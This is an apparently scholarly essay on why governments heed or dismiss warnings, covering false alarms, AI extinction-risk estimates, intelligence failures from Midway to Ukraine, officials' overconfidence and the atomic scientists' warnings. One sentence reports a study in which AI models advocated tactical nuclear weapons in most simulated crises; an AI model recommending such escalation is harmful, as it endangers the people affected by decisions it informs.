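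*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) points out that most earlier research on hazards had found no cry-wolf effect. This included studies of hurricanes and floods, and a 2010 study of tornadoes by Schultz and colleagues, published after Simmons and Sutter's work. Casualty figures are also only indirect evidence of how people respond to warnings, so Trainor and colleagues asked households what they had done, in surveys within a month of a warned storm.

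Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio for tornado warnings were less likely to take any protective action. A ratio ten percentage points higher went with odds of acting that were about 18 per cent lower. But the simple correlations were very weak, and the team urges caution. About 74 per cent of tornado warnings in the preceding five years had been false, yet nearly two-thirds of the people surveyed put the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10. Once other factors were taken into account, the actual ratio in their county did not predict their answers. It is hard to see how people could tire of false alarms they had not noticed, so something else about those counties may explain part of the difference.

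The survey's respondents also meant different things by "false alarm". About 41 per cent described it as a reasonable warning of something that then did not happen, and 35 per cent as a warning that nobody had good reason to give. Someone who explains afterwards why their warning was reasonable may lose less trust than someone who keeps quiet, though the survey did not test this.

Unlike householders, officials have staff who can find out why an alarm was false and keep a record of which sources are reliable, so they ought to be better at telling whether a false alarm came from bad luck or bad judgement. But a minister who mobilises for nothing has spent public money and may have to answer for it, whereas a family sheltering from a tornado loses only a few minutes. Officials also face enemies who create false alarms on purpose. From the late 1960s Egypt held yearly exercises near the Suez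 Canal, and Copple describes how these led Israeli analysts to expect troops there every autumn.

Simmons and Sutter measured how false alarms affect the public, but nobody seems to have done the same for officials. The evidence on officials comes from cases such as the Dutch and the French in 1940, which scholars study because an attack came. Repeated false alarms probably weaken an official's response somewhat, but the tornado percentages can't be used to estimate how much.

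### Small chances of enormous losses

The rule for acting becomes awkward when the loss is very large, because it then justifies precautions against very unlikely events. If the loss in the example were a million units instead of a thousand, the 50-unit measure would be worth taking at a probability of 1 in 10,000. People who warn of human extinction often reason this way. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, roughly the death toll of the Second World War, and few precautions would cause a loss anywhere near that large. Some also count all the people who would never be born, which makes the loss so large that almost any probability is enough to justify acting.

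The first part of this argument makes sense. Nobody can learn from an extinction, and governments already pay for precautions against improbable disasters such as reactor accidents. But it is hard to say how improbable a disaster is and whether a precaution would work.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has a sound estimate of the probability of extinction by AI. Forecasters usually base a probability on how often similar events have happened, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Sometimes they can calculate a probability from a reliable theory instead. They can do this for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people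 govern AI, and no such theory exists for either.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously. In a forecasting tournament that ran for months in late 2022, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among experienced forecasters. The 75th-percentile estimate among the experts was at least a hundred times the 25th-percentile estimate among the forecasters. Few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading one another.

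Officials also cannot settle the matter by trusting whoever has the best record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1 per cent. Showing reliably that this forecaster is worse would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts, or about a trillion under another common scoring method. Officials therefore cannot tell from a good record on elections whether someone exaggerates the probability of very rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many forecasters do, since people who already fear AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting.

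They also object on political grounds. They argue that a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that a guessed probability is not enough, especially when the restrictions burden some people much more than others. They compare the argument from enormous losses to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance that God exists makes belief rational because the reward is infinite. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

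Aryeh Englander, replying on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that carried the essay, pointed out that the uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident of that. Englander accepts that policies should be worth having if the risk is low, but thinks they should also be worth having if it is high.

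An official who won't name a probability still has to decide, and turning down a measure with a threshold of 0.2 per cent means acting as if the probability were lower than that. A wide range of estimates can be good enough for some choices. The middle half of the AI experts in the tournament gave figures between 0.25 and 12 per cent, all of which are above the threshold for the 1-unit measure in the earlier table and below the threshold for the 250-unit measure. Their disagreement matters for the measures in between. The more sceptical forecasters would dispute even the 1-unit measure, though they would lose little if it were adopted.

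Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for justification is harder to answer, but officials who applied it consistently would have to give up a good deal of ordinary national security work. Governments routinely act on judgements about whether a foreign leader will start a war, and these also rest on few comparable cases and a great deal of opinion. Copple notes that any assignment of warning is subjective. The demand is most persuasive against costly or coercive measures and much less persuasive against research, monitoring and planning, which restrict almost nobody.

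Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, proposes reporting the uncertainty separately. He imagines that someone has seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. One side in six is known to have a star, and he calls this proportion belief. As many as four in six could have stars, which he calls plausibility. The gap between the two is ignorance, which a single probability does not show. An expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 per cent might have strong evidence, a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe and three-quarters against. Another might give the same figure with almost no evidence, split in the same proportion.

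Lohn suggests that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is for the danger and how strong it is against. The answers would help them decide whether to pay for protection or for research first, since research is most valuable when little is known. But the answers would not set a threshold for acting. In the second case, belief is 0.1 per cent and plausibility 99.7 per cent, a range wide enough to be consistent with almost any decision. New evidence on AI narrows that range only slowly. Lohn mentions a study in which AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulations, but the study doesn't establish how a real crisis would unfold or how far leaders would defer to a machine.

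Officials must also pay for protection against AI and other dangers from the same budget. In the example, a 10-unit measure passes the test for each of the 206 credible-looking warnings, but taking all 206 measures would cost 2,060 units. An official with 500 units could fund only 50 of them and would have to rank them by how much each saves per unit spent. If a warner can claim an unlimited loss, that warning goes to the top of the ranking however weak its evidence. Anyone can easily claim a larger loss, so officials are right to ask for evidence of the probability before giving weight to the size of the loss. They are also right to prefer measures that help against several dangers at once.

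Policymakers cannot solve the problem of false alarms by attending only to the dangers they know. Thomas Schelling warned in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book against "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely".

### Waiting for certainty

An official who distrusts all these estimates may prefer to wait until the danger is plain. Military planners call this waiting for unambiguous warning, meaning warning that makes clear what will happen, when and how. Copple once watched a group of American planners try to define the term, and after more than 90 minutes they disagreed more than when they had started.

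In 1973, Israel relied on getting 48 hours' clear notice of an Egyptian attack, enough to call up its reserves. Its analysts watched Egypt's airfields because Egyptian doctrine called for opening a war with a bombing campaign. They believed Egypt would not fight without long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles. But Egypt had decided Israel's air defences were too strong, and planned a ground attack across the Suez Canal instead. It massed its troops under cover of a yearly exercise and, two days before the attack, appeared to send 20,000 reservists home. Israeli commanders realised on 5 October that this was not an exercise. They called up part of the reserves the next morning, and the war began that day.

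Copple advises making plans that start while the warning is still ambiguous. She said in an interview that clear confirmation is "nice to have" but normally comes in the form of the attack itself. The threshold for action supports her advice, because waiting for certainty means setting the threshold at 100 per cent, which makes sense only for a measure that costs as much as all the harm it would prevent.

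Governments sometimes dismiss a warning that comes in time. American and British intelligence warned of the Russian invasion of Ukraine three months ahead, and Russian field hospitals near the border confirmed it days before the attack in February 2022. France and Germany were still surprised, because they refused to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious.

Copple thinks there have been dozens of failures for every success like Ukraine. But her examples are all wars that happened, so they cannot show how often early action would have been wasted. Her advice is safest where the first steps are cheap and reversible. A plan that called for an invasion in response to an ambiguous warning would risk repeating the mistake of the Iraq war.

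## Why officials discount warnings and when they listen

France and Germany dismissed the warnings about Ukraine in 2022 even though a contingency plan would have required little of them, so a high threshold for action does not explain their response. Some scholars blame the officials in such cases, while others think that most warnings are too vague to use. A more recent view is that a warning is an attempt to persuade, and can fail because of who gives it and who receives it, whatever its merits. The disagreement affects whether people who give warnings should spend their time gathering better evidence or earning the trust of somebody in the minister's office.

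### Why an official may not want to believe it

George and Holl (1997), in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, a report for the Carnegie Corporation of New York, examined the warning-response gap, or why governments with early warning of a conflict so often fail to prevent it. They noted that specialists agree prevention has no chance without early warning. The report analyzes how policymakers think and work and does not compare cases statistically.

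Officials discount warnings partly because they receive too many to deal with. In January 2019 the US Director of National Intelligence testified that the world was vulnerable to a large outbreak of disease, but he also warned of growing threats from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and environmental change. Dahl (2020), in *Warnings Unheeded, Again*, observes that leaders need something more specific before anyone can reasonably expect them to decide where to act.

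An official who accepts a warning must also decide what to do about it, and all the options may be costly or dangerous. This gives him a motive to find fault with the evidence, because he can put off the decision while the danger is unproven. George and Holl also point to the fear of being wrong. An official who acts against a danger that never appears has visibly wasted money or provoked a neighbouring country. If he waits and the harm comes, he can often share the blame with others who waited. A warning may also imply that existing policy has failed, which is unwelcome to the people who made it and will have to defend it.

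The main strength of George and Holl's account is that it shows how officials can reason like this without being foolish or lazy, and can sometimes be right to wait. Its weakness is that the same pressures are present almost all the time. Officials who did act on warnings were also busy and worried about being wrong, so the pressures explain why a warning might fail better than why one succeeds. The phrase "missed opportunities" also assumes that there was something to miss, so a historian who uses it has to show that officials could have known enough to choose a different response and that it would have worked.

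### Specific warnings and receptive officials

Erik Dahl, a former US naval intelligence officer, puts more of the blame on the warnings. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), he compared attacks that succeeded with attacks that American forces or police stopped, to see what was missing when prevention failed. He found that governments stopped attacks when they had precise tactical intelligence and decision makers willing to listen to it and act on it, a willingness he calls receptivity. He rejects the usual explanations for failure, that good warnings get lost in the noise or that analysts lack the imagination to "connect the dots".

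The warning before the Battle of Midway succeeded. In the spring of 1942, US Navy codebreakers worked out that the Japanese were going to attack Midway, an American base in the Pacific, and roughly when. Admiral Chester Nimitz believed them and had his carriers waiting. In 1993 the FBI had an informant in a group planning to bomb landmarks in New York, and arrested the plotters before they could act. By contrast, American officials had no specific intelligence about al-Qaeda's plot to bomb the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania before the attacks in 1998.

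Warnings usually precede failures too, but most are broad and long-term. In *Interview with Assoc. Prof. Erik J. Dahl* (Journal of Intelligence Research and Studies, 2024), Dahl says these are too often "not the right kind". He adds that police foil most terrorist plots through basic police work or because someone, such as a neighbour, reported something worrying. Complicated plots are the easiest to stop because they need more people and time, while a lone attacker is much harder to catch.

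The table compares three cases from his book with the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, which he discusses in the interview.

| Case | The warning | The officials | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway, 1942 | Precise | Believed it | US carriers surprised the Japanese fleet |
| New York, 1993 | Precise | Acted on it | The FBI arrested the plotters |
| US embassies, 1998 | Broad | Paid it little attention | Al-Qaeda bombed both embassies |
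| Israel, 2023 | Reportedly included the attack plan | Did not believe it | Hamas attacked |

In the three older cases, precise warnings and receptive officials go together, which makes it hard to tell which of them mattered. They may not be separate causes, because officials pay more attention to a precise warning. The Israeli case helps to separate them, because there a precise warning was evidently not enough. According to reports that Dahl mentions, Israeli intelligence had a copy of the attack plan well before October, but leaders were convinced that Hamas neither would nor could carry out anything so large. Women who watched the border gave some of the last-minute warnings, and their male superiors did not listen.

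Pearl Harbor is harder to classify because reviewers interpret Dahl's explanation differently. Jamie Sculerati, who reviewed *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* for Strategic Studies Quarterly, takes Dahl to mean that the information was available but commanders were not receptive to it. Another reviewer in the same journal says Dahl also blames a lack of tactical intelligence. The comparison with Midway is also not quite fair, because the United States was already at war with Japan by 1942 and Nimitz had little reason to think a Japanese attack improbable.

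Sculerati objects that Dahl overlooks a difference between soldiers and police. Military commanders are used to uncertainty and may act on incomplete information if they trust the source, but law enforcement officials must build cases that stand up in court, and often set ambiguous information aside. Precise intelligence may therefore matter more in the terrorism cases partly because of who received it. If so, a warner should find out what kind of evidence an office normally uses before deciding that its staff are unreceptive.

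A more basic problem is that if receptive officials are defined as those who listen to warnings and act on them, the claim that they act on warnings is true by definition. Dahl gives a more useful description in the interview, where he says receptivity requires a close, trusting relationship between leaders and their intelligence advisers. American military leaders, for example, have often taken courses alongside intelligence officers and already know them when they later serve together. Researchers could observe such relationships before any warning arrives, and then check whether commanders who have them respond better than others.

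### Persuading a particular official

Christoph Meyer, a professor at King's College London, noticed that media coverage of disasters often includes the claim that people in power disregarded good warnings. The 1994 genocide in Rwanda is one of the most striking examples. According to King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019), he wondered whether the literature exaggerates the quality of the warnings and underestimates how hard it is for officials to know whom to believe.

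In *Warning about War*, Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto study how three states and three international bodies received warnings about Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine. In the opening chapter, *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts* (2019), they ask under what conditions a warning persuades foreign policymakers to pay more attention, change their views and mobilise for action. They compare cases with one another and follow them over time, which lets them ask, as a study of a single disaster cannot, why policymakers accept some warnings from some sources and reject others.

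Rwanda shows how hard it can be to judge a warning when it arrives. In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers there, cabled UN headquarters in New York with an informant's account of hidden weapons and of orders to register Tutsi in the capital, apparently to kill them. Dallaire was relying on one informant and could not rule out a trap, so the warning was less clear then than it looks now. He also wanted to raid the weapons stores, months after gunmen in Somalia had killed UN peacekeepers inspecting weapons sites. Headquarters told him not to, and the genocide began in April. The officials in New York faced a frightening option, as George and Holl would expect, but they also had a real doubt about the source.

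Meyer and colleagues conclude that a small number of factors, including the characteristics of the conflict, the political context and the relationship between source and recipient, shape distinct "paths of persuasion". Some warners, such as diplomats, country desk officers and intelligence analysts, are inside the political system. Others, such as foreign correspondents and the staff of non-governmental organisations, are outside it. This could matter because a desk officer can go back to the minister next week with better evidence, which an aid worker usually cannot do. The minister may also suspect the aid worker of wanting an intervention and choosing evidence to support it.

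Even an insider usually has to persuade more than one person. In the American system, as Copple notes, people in several jobs look at the information before it reaches anyone with the authority to decide, and any of them may get it wrong. An official may therefore reject a message that is weaker or more alarming than the one the warner sent.

Meyer presents the book as a challenge to accounts that blame decision makers for a lack of receptivity and political will. It challenges Dahl only partly, because the relationship between source and recipient is very close to what he now means by receptivity. Meyer and colleagues differ from him more in taking seriously that an official may have had good reason not to believe a warning. Their approach is also better suited to explaining why one warning succeeds and another fails. But unless the factors have definite weights, a historian could fit them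 to almost any outcome afterwards.

A persuasive warning may also be false, as the warnings about Iraqi weapons in 2003 were. Meyer hopes warners will use the research to communicate better, but dishonest or mistaken warners could use it too. He also hopes it will become easier to hold officials accountable when they reject warnings from trustworthy and authoritative sources. That would help counter the fear of being wrong, because officials who did nothing could no longer count on sharing the blame, but it might also push them into accepting false warnings from people with good reputations.

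### The summer of 2001

From the spring of 2001, US intelligence agencies repeatedly reported that al-Qaeda was preparing an attack. The best-known report, the President's Daily Brief of 6 August, was titled "Bin Laden Determined to Strike in US". In it, analysts told President George W. Bush that Osama bin Laden had for years wanted to attack inside the country, and that the FBI had seen suspicious activity consistent with preparations for hijackings. They gave no date or target, named nobody in the plot, and did not mention flying aircraft into buildings. Dahl points out that none of the warnings that spring and summer referred to the plot that became the attacks of 11 September.

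The 9/11 Commission, which reported in 2004, considered a failure of imagination the most important of the government's failures. It meant that leaders had not understood how grave the threat was, and that no agency routinely worked out how such an attack might happen and which signs would come first. The phrase is sometimes taken to mean that nobody had thought of using aircraft as weapons, but government agencies, think tanks and scholars had examined the possibility for years in exercises and scenarios. The commission wanted to make imagination part of ordinary procedure. A contributor to Lawfare notes that the commission's remit was to reshape government against the terrorist threats of the time, and people with that task will naturally look for faults that a reorganisation can fix.

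Dahl disputes some of the commission's findings and does not think more imagination is the answer. The August brief supports his view, because it did not contain enough for a president to stop the plot. But other parts of the government had more precise evidence. In July an FBI agent in Phoenix had written about extremists training at American flight schools. In August agents in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had aroused suspicion at a flight school there. There is no sign that either report reached the president. An analyst who had already worked out how hijackers might use an aircraft as a bomb would have had a reason to ask about flight schools, so imagination and precise intelligence are less opposed than Dahl suggests.

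The pressures George and Holl describe were present too. The administration was new and busy with other subjects, and before 11 September a war against al-Qaeda in Afghanistan would have been very hard to justify. Short of war, the White House could have pressed FBI field offices and airlines much harder to look for possible hijackers. This would have taken little effort, and the August brief was probably specific enough to justify it, but it might not have stopped the plot.

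Lack of access explains little here. The CIA's director regularly briefed the president in person, and Richard Clarke gave his warnings from inside the White House. Some of the new officials may have discounted Clarke because he had also served the previous administration. Dahl considers Bush and his advisers unreceptive, though much less so than Donald Trump at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

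After the attacks, officials became very receptive to warnings. American leaders gave the intelligence agencies new and largely unchecked powers to monitor their own citizens. Dahl writes that these programmes caused a scandal and added little to the country's security. Officials seem to listen most readily just after a disaster, when they are least likely to consider a countermeasure's drawbacks.

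### Germany before the invasion of Ukraine

Germany in early 2022 can be used to test whether better warnings from outside government would have helped. In *Caught off guard?*, Michaels (2024) examined what selected researchers at German think tanks and universities published or said about Russia and Ukraine between 1 November 2021 and 23 February 2022, the day before the invasion. She also interviewed outside experts and policymakers. She judged whether warnings were timely, accurate and convincing, criteria that other scholars had proposed for both intelligence services and outside experts. She found a steady flow of warnings that met all three.

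The experts she interviewed, some of whom policymakers had consulted, said that the government had little interest in discussing a large-scale attack. Foreign policy officials had assumed that the severe consequences would keep Moscow from invading openly. Some later admitted that they had not been receptive enough to early warnings from eastern Europe. Officials were also sceptical of the intelligence that the Americans and British had disclosed, because they did not know its sources. Their scepticism was reasonable, especially after Iraq, but it meant that the allies could not easily have persuaded them by disclosing more such conclusions.

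Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, warned of Russia's invasion of Ukraine later than other Western services. Eight days before the invasion, it told a parliamentary committee that Russia was ready to attack at any time but had not given the order. The service's head, Bruno Kahl, has since said that it was confident two weeks ahead that Russia would invade. He has also complained that people brushed off its warnings as "fearmongering and pomposity". Yet he arrived in Kyiv the evening before the invasion and reportedly had to escape by driving for 40 hours. Michaels does not settle how much of the fault lay with the service and how much with the people who read its reports.

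Her third standard, that warnings be convincing, is awkward because it covers both whether warners have shown they can persuade policymakers that events matter and whether they judge the danger in clear and accessible terms. German policymakers remained largely unpersuaded, so the warnings can only have been convincing in being clear and well supported. Meyer and colleagues can explain this failure to persuade better than Dahl can. American and British officials consult outside experts more regularly than German officials do, and the experts learn from this what policymakers need to know. German officials sought more of these exchanges just before and after the invasion, but the experts told Michaels that interest had since waned again.

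Even if a German minister had consulted widely in January 2022, he might well have heard respectable experts disagree about whether Russia would launch a large-scale invasion. Some scholars, working from selected English-language publications, have argued that many if not most think-tank analysts and academics failed to foresee one. Michaels chose particular experts and knew how events had turned out, so this evidence shows that good warnings were available, but not that a minister could easily have picked them out.

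The American government's problem was instead that it had no good way to respond. Its intelligence agencies identified the likely Russian invasion, the period in which it would come and several ways it might unfold. They made much of this public, and the director of the CIA flew to Moscow to deliver a warning in person. By Dahl's standard the warning was unusually precise, and American leaders plainly believed it. Yet according to The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, the policy response did not match the warning's clarity or urgency. Police can arrest a terrorist cell, but the United States had no comparable way to stop the Russian army and was not willing to fight it. George and Holl's account fits Washington better than Berlin, where many officials never reached the point of choosing a response.

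### Numbers and overconfidence

Experiments can show how officials respond to the same warning in different forms, which case studies cannot. Experts who prefer vague words to numerical probabilities often argue that precise numbers could bias readers. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this belief in survey experiments with national security professionals. Decision makers who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information.

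A numerical probability should make it easier for a warner to ask for an investigation, and perhaps harder to ask for something drastic. The effect probably also depends on which option the official considers risky, such as shutting down a laboratory or leaving it open. But Friedman and colleagues found that when the professionals estimated the probabilities themselves, having to give numbers magnified their overconfidence, particularly among those whose estimates were already poor.

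Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) measured officials' overconfidence on a much larger scale. He surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who were studying at four institutions in North America and Europe. In most groups, more than 90 per cent of the students took part. Each participant estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, which produced 63,130 judgements in total.

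Statements that the survey's participants gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true only 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. All nineteen groups were overconfident, and 96 per cent of participants would have scored better if they had been less certain in every answer. An official who is almost sure that a danger can be ruled out may therefore be too sure. But the 32 per cent figure does not apply to predictions of catastrophe, because most of those are false, whereas many of the survey's statements were true.

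Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) found that officials were especially prone to false positives, meaning they tended to believe false statements. Friedman describes a "tendency towards confirming rather than refuting possibilities they are asked to consider". This tendency might lead officials either to believe warnings too readily or, as the warning literature describes, to discount them, depending on which possibility they have in mind. An official who considers whether an enemy will attack may be too quick to say yes, as in the case of Iraq, while one who considers whether present policy will keep the peace may be too quick to say yes to that. Friedman recommends that intelligence analysts always consider several hypotheses, which would also be a sensible way to present a warning.

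Before taking the survey, some randomly chosen participants spent two minutes learning about earlier groups' overconfidence. They assessed uncertainty significantly better than the others, though the study does not show whether the effect would last until a real crisis. Friedman accepts that people put less effort into a survey than into a real decision, so his results describe intuition. He argues that intuition still matters because first impressions shape later judgements and because officials often must decide quickly and under stress.

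Some of Friedman's participants answered in words such as "likely" instead of percentages. This made no meaningful difference, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that numbers magnify overconfidence. Analysts may also differ from the officials they serve. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found that the analysts were underconfident. If both patterns are common, underconfident analysts are writing for overconfident officials, and cautious words such as "possibly" may do little to persuade officials who are already sure.

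### A danger with no date, no precedent and no enemy

Most of these studies concern wars and terrorist attacks, so applying them to a technological accident takes some guesswork. Dahl's theory is the most discouraging for someone who warns of one. An accident involves no plot to intercept, so the precise intelligence that stops attacks may arrive only after the accident has begun, or never, and broad warnings would have little effect. However, Dahl has also applied the theory to pandemics, where the specific evidence comes mainly from medical surveillance rather than spies. The equivalent for a new technology would be inspections, test results and reports from the people who work on it, who are placed much like a neighbour who notices something odd next door. A warner who took Dahl's advice would focus more on showing that a particular safeguard fails than on saying that the technology could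 kill millions.

Dahl's theory leaves out some benefits of broad warnings. He asks what stopped an attack, and when an attack is already in preparation, the answer is naturally precise information. Research programmes and equipment stockpiles take years to build, so governments usually have to start them with only a broad warning.

On George and Holl's account, officials will find it very easy to put off acting on an undated danger, because waiting another month is never plainly a mistake. Resistance should be strongest where the government is counting on the technology for prosperity or military strength, since the warning implies that its policy is wrong. The lack of an enemy makes the problem worse, because familiar options such as deterrence and sanctions don't work against an accident. A warner who brings a workable option should therefore do better than one who brings only more evidence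 of the danger.

Meyer and colleagues' approach suggests that some officials will accept evidence that others reject. Much will depend on whether they trust the source. Officials are more likely to believe scientists they already know than strangers, whether or not those scientists are right. Such trust takes years to build, so a warner who first meets officials when the danger is already urgent is probably too late.

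Officials' reactions may show which account fits a particular case. If they ignore a vague warning and then act on a precise one about the same danger, that supports Dahl's account. If they act only when somebody offers a less demanding response, the demands of the earlier proposal were probably the obstacle. If they accept from a trusted adviser the same evidence and proposal they had rejected from a stranger, the relationship explains the change. Governments rarely arrange such comparisons, but people who warn about a technology for years usually try more than one message, messenger and proposal, and officials' papers sometimes show which worked.

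## How governments heard the atomic scientists

Between 1939 and 1946 a small group of physicists gave the American and British governments two warnings about the atomic bomb. They first warned that Germany might build one. Towards the end of the war, some of them warned that the American bomb would endanger the United States itself, because other countries would build their own. The American government eventually spent about two billion dollars on a bomb, initially because it feared a German one. The later warnings had no visible effect on how it used the weapon.

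The atomic scientists' warning that a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere got a hearing even though it named no enemy. Their later warnings differed from the earlier ones not only in the source of the danger but also in what they asked for, and they came much later. This history therefore does not establish that governments hear a warning only when it names an enemy, though such a pattern would help explain why national security professionals today rank misuse of AI above loss of control.

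### An enemy may get this first

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atom and releases more neutrons, which split more atoms. His *Reminiscences* (1968) gives the liveliest account of what followed, but he tape-recorded it many years later and tends to portray himself favorably.

By early 1939 physicists knew that neutrons could split uranium. Enrico Fermi, who worked with Leo Szilard at Columbia University, called a chain reaction a remote possibility and put it at 10 per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10 per cent is not remote if it may kill you. Szilard and Fermi both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and keeping the results out of the journals. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor he knew, rented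 a gram of radium, and in March confirmed with Walter Zinn that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

The US Navy heard first, in spring 1939, when Fermi cautiously explained the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction to a naval committee. The Navy took no action, though one of its advisers phoned another physicist to ask who Fermi was and whether he was a Fascist. In July, Szilard asked the Navy for research money. It declined but asked him to keep it informed.

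Szilard and Eugene Wigner then drove to Long Island to ask Albert Einstein to warn the Belgians against selling Germany uranium from the Congo. Alexander Sachs, an economist who had worked for the New Deal, told Szilard that the matter belonged in the White House and offered to take a letter there himself. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*, signed on 2 August, Einstein (1939) wrote that a chain reaction now looked almost certain. He was much less certain that a bomb could be built, and thought it might be too heavy for an aircraft, but wrote that one carried by boat might destroy a whole port. His evidence about Germany was thin. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines, and a German official's son worked at a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating some of the American experiments.

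AI employees were still echoing Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 2026, but its requests were modest. Einstein suggested that the president appoint someone he trusted, perhaps unofficially, to keep in touch with the physicists, attend to the uranium supply and find private money for experiments.

Sachs saw the President on 11 October, ten weeks later, after war had broken out in Europe. Roosevelt appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, and it met on 21 October. The physicists wanted the government's approval and had not planned to ask for money, but the Army's representative, Colonel Adamson, asked how much they needed. Szilard said $2,000 for graphite, or perhaps $6,000 including the experiments that would follow. Adamson replied that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars in any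 case. Wigner said politely that if weapons mattered so little, perhaps the Army could manage on a smaller budget, and Adamson gave them the $2,000.

The money did not arrive until the spring of 1940. By Szilard's account, nobody in the United States had done any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium since the end of June 1939. When the committee prepared to meet again, Briggs at first objected to inviting Szilard and Fermi because their work was secret. In June he dissolved a technical advisory group at its first meeting. He explained that if the government spent half a million dollars on uranium and got nothing, Congress might ask why it had listened to foreigners and recent citizens. Columbia finally got a $40,000 contract that autumn.

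In Britain the warning came from two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940) described a bomb as powerful as 1,000 tons of dynamite, which would probably destroy the centre of a large city and kill people downwind with radiation. They argued that no shelter would be effective, that the best reply to a German bomb was the threat of a British one, and that it would be too late to start building one once Germany had the bomb. They knew of no German project, but reasoned from published physics that there could be one, and listed what intelligence officers might look for, such as German purchases of uranium and the whereabouts of the chemist Klaus Clusius. They also said that the weakest part of their case was their estimate of the "critical size" above which uranium would explode, about a pound, and that separating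 a small sample of the right kind of uranium would settle the figure.

According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Frisch and Peierls took their memorandum to their colleague Mark Oliphant, who sent it to Sir Henry Tizard, head of the government's committee on air warfare science. Tizard had the physicist G. P. Thomson convene a committee of experts. As refugees, Frisch and Peierls could not join, but Thomson made them consultants. The committee's report in the summer of 1941 had considerable influence in the United States. Szilard agrees, saying that the American work had low priority until the British called a uranium bomb practical. The American government had compartmentalized the relevant facts, forbidding Harold Urey, who was working on separating uranium, to discuss large-scale separation with Szilard or Fermi.

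This history fits Erik Dahl's view that precise warnings succeed where broad ones fail. Einstein had described a possibility, whereas Frisch and Peierls described a device, its size and a way to check the doubtful figure. But Britain was already at war, so its officials may have been readier to listen to any warning. Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the critical mass, though precise, was also wrong. A plain sphere of uranium-235 needs about 50 kilograms, roughly a hundred times their figure.

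The warning about a German bomb was also a false alarm, though a reasonable one. Germany never came close to building a bomb. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*, Einstein later said he would "have never lifted a finger" if he had known the Germans would fail.

### Our own programme endangers us

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the Allied bomb project. He thought the bomb could not stay secret for long. He wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union about it before using it, without giving away the designs, so that the three could agree on control before an arms race began. He met Churchill in May 1944 but failed to persuade him. In August, with the help of Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter, he met Roosevelt, who seemed friendlier.

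A few weeks later the two leaders met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), titled after the British code name for the project, they rejected the idea of telling the world about the project as a step towards international control. They agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan "after mature consideration", and ordered inquiries into Bohr to ensure that he was "responsible for no leakage of information particularly to the Russians".

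On 22 September Roosevelt summoned Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research. Bush (1944), in *Bush's Memo of Conference*, noted that the President was "very much disturbed" about security and wanted to know whether people trusted Bohr and how Frankfurter had heard of the project. Bush vouched for Bohr, and so did Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser. The next day Bush talked to General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the bomb project, who was strict about secrecy. Both men were responsible for keeping the project secret, but they worried less about Bohr than the politicians did. Bush wrote in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that neither saw much danger that Bohr would give away real secrets.

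Bush knew only second-hand what Bohr wanted. He believed that it included threatening Germany with the bomb, which he thought futile, and Anglo-American control after the war. If that was how Bohr's proposal sounded in Washington, it had changed a good deal on the way. Yet Bush was worried about much the same thing as Bohr. He feared that too close a partnership with Britain would damage relations with the Soviet Union, but even he, an insider of the highest rank, could not tell the President so with Cherwell in the room. He complained to James Conant, his colleague in running the research, that Roosevelt was settling post-war policy without advice, and proposed that the President's regular advisers insist on giving it.

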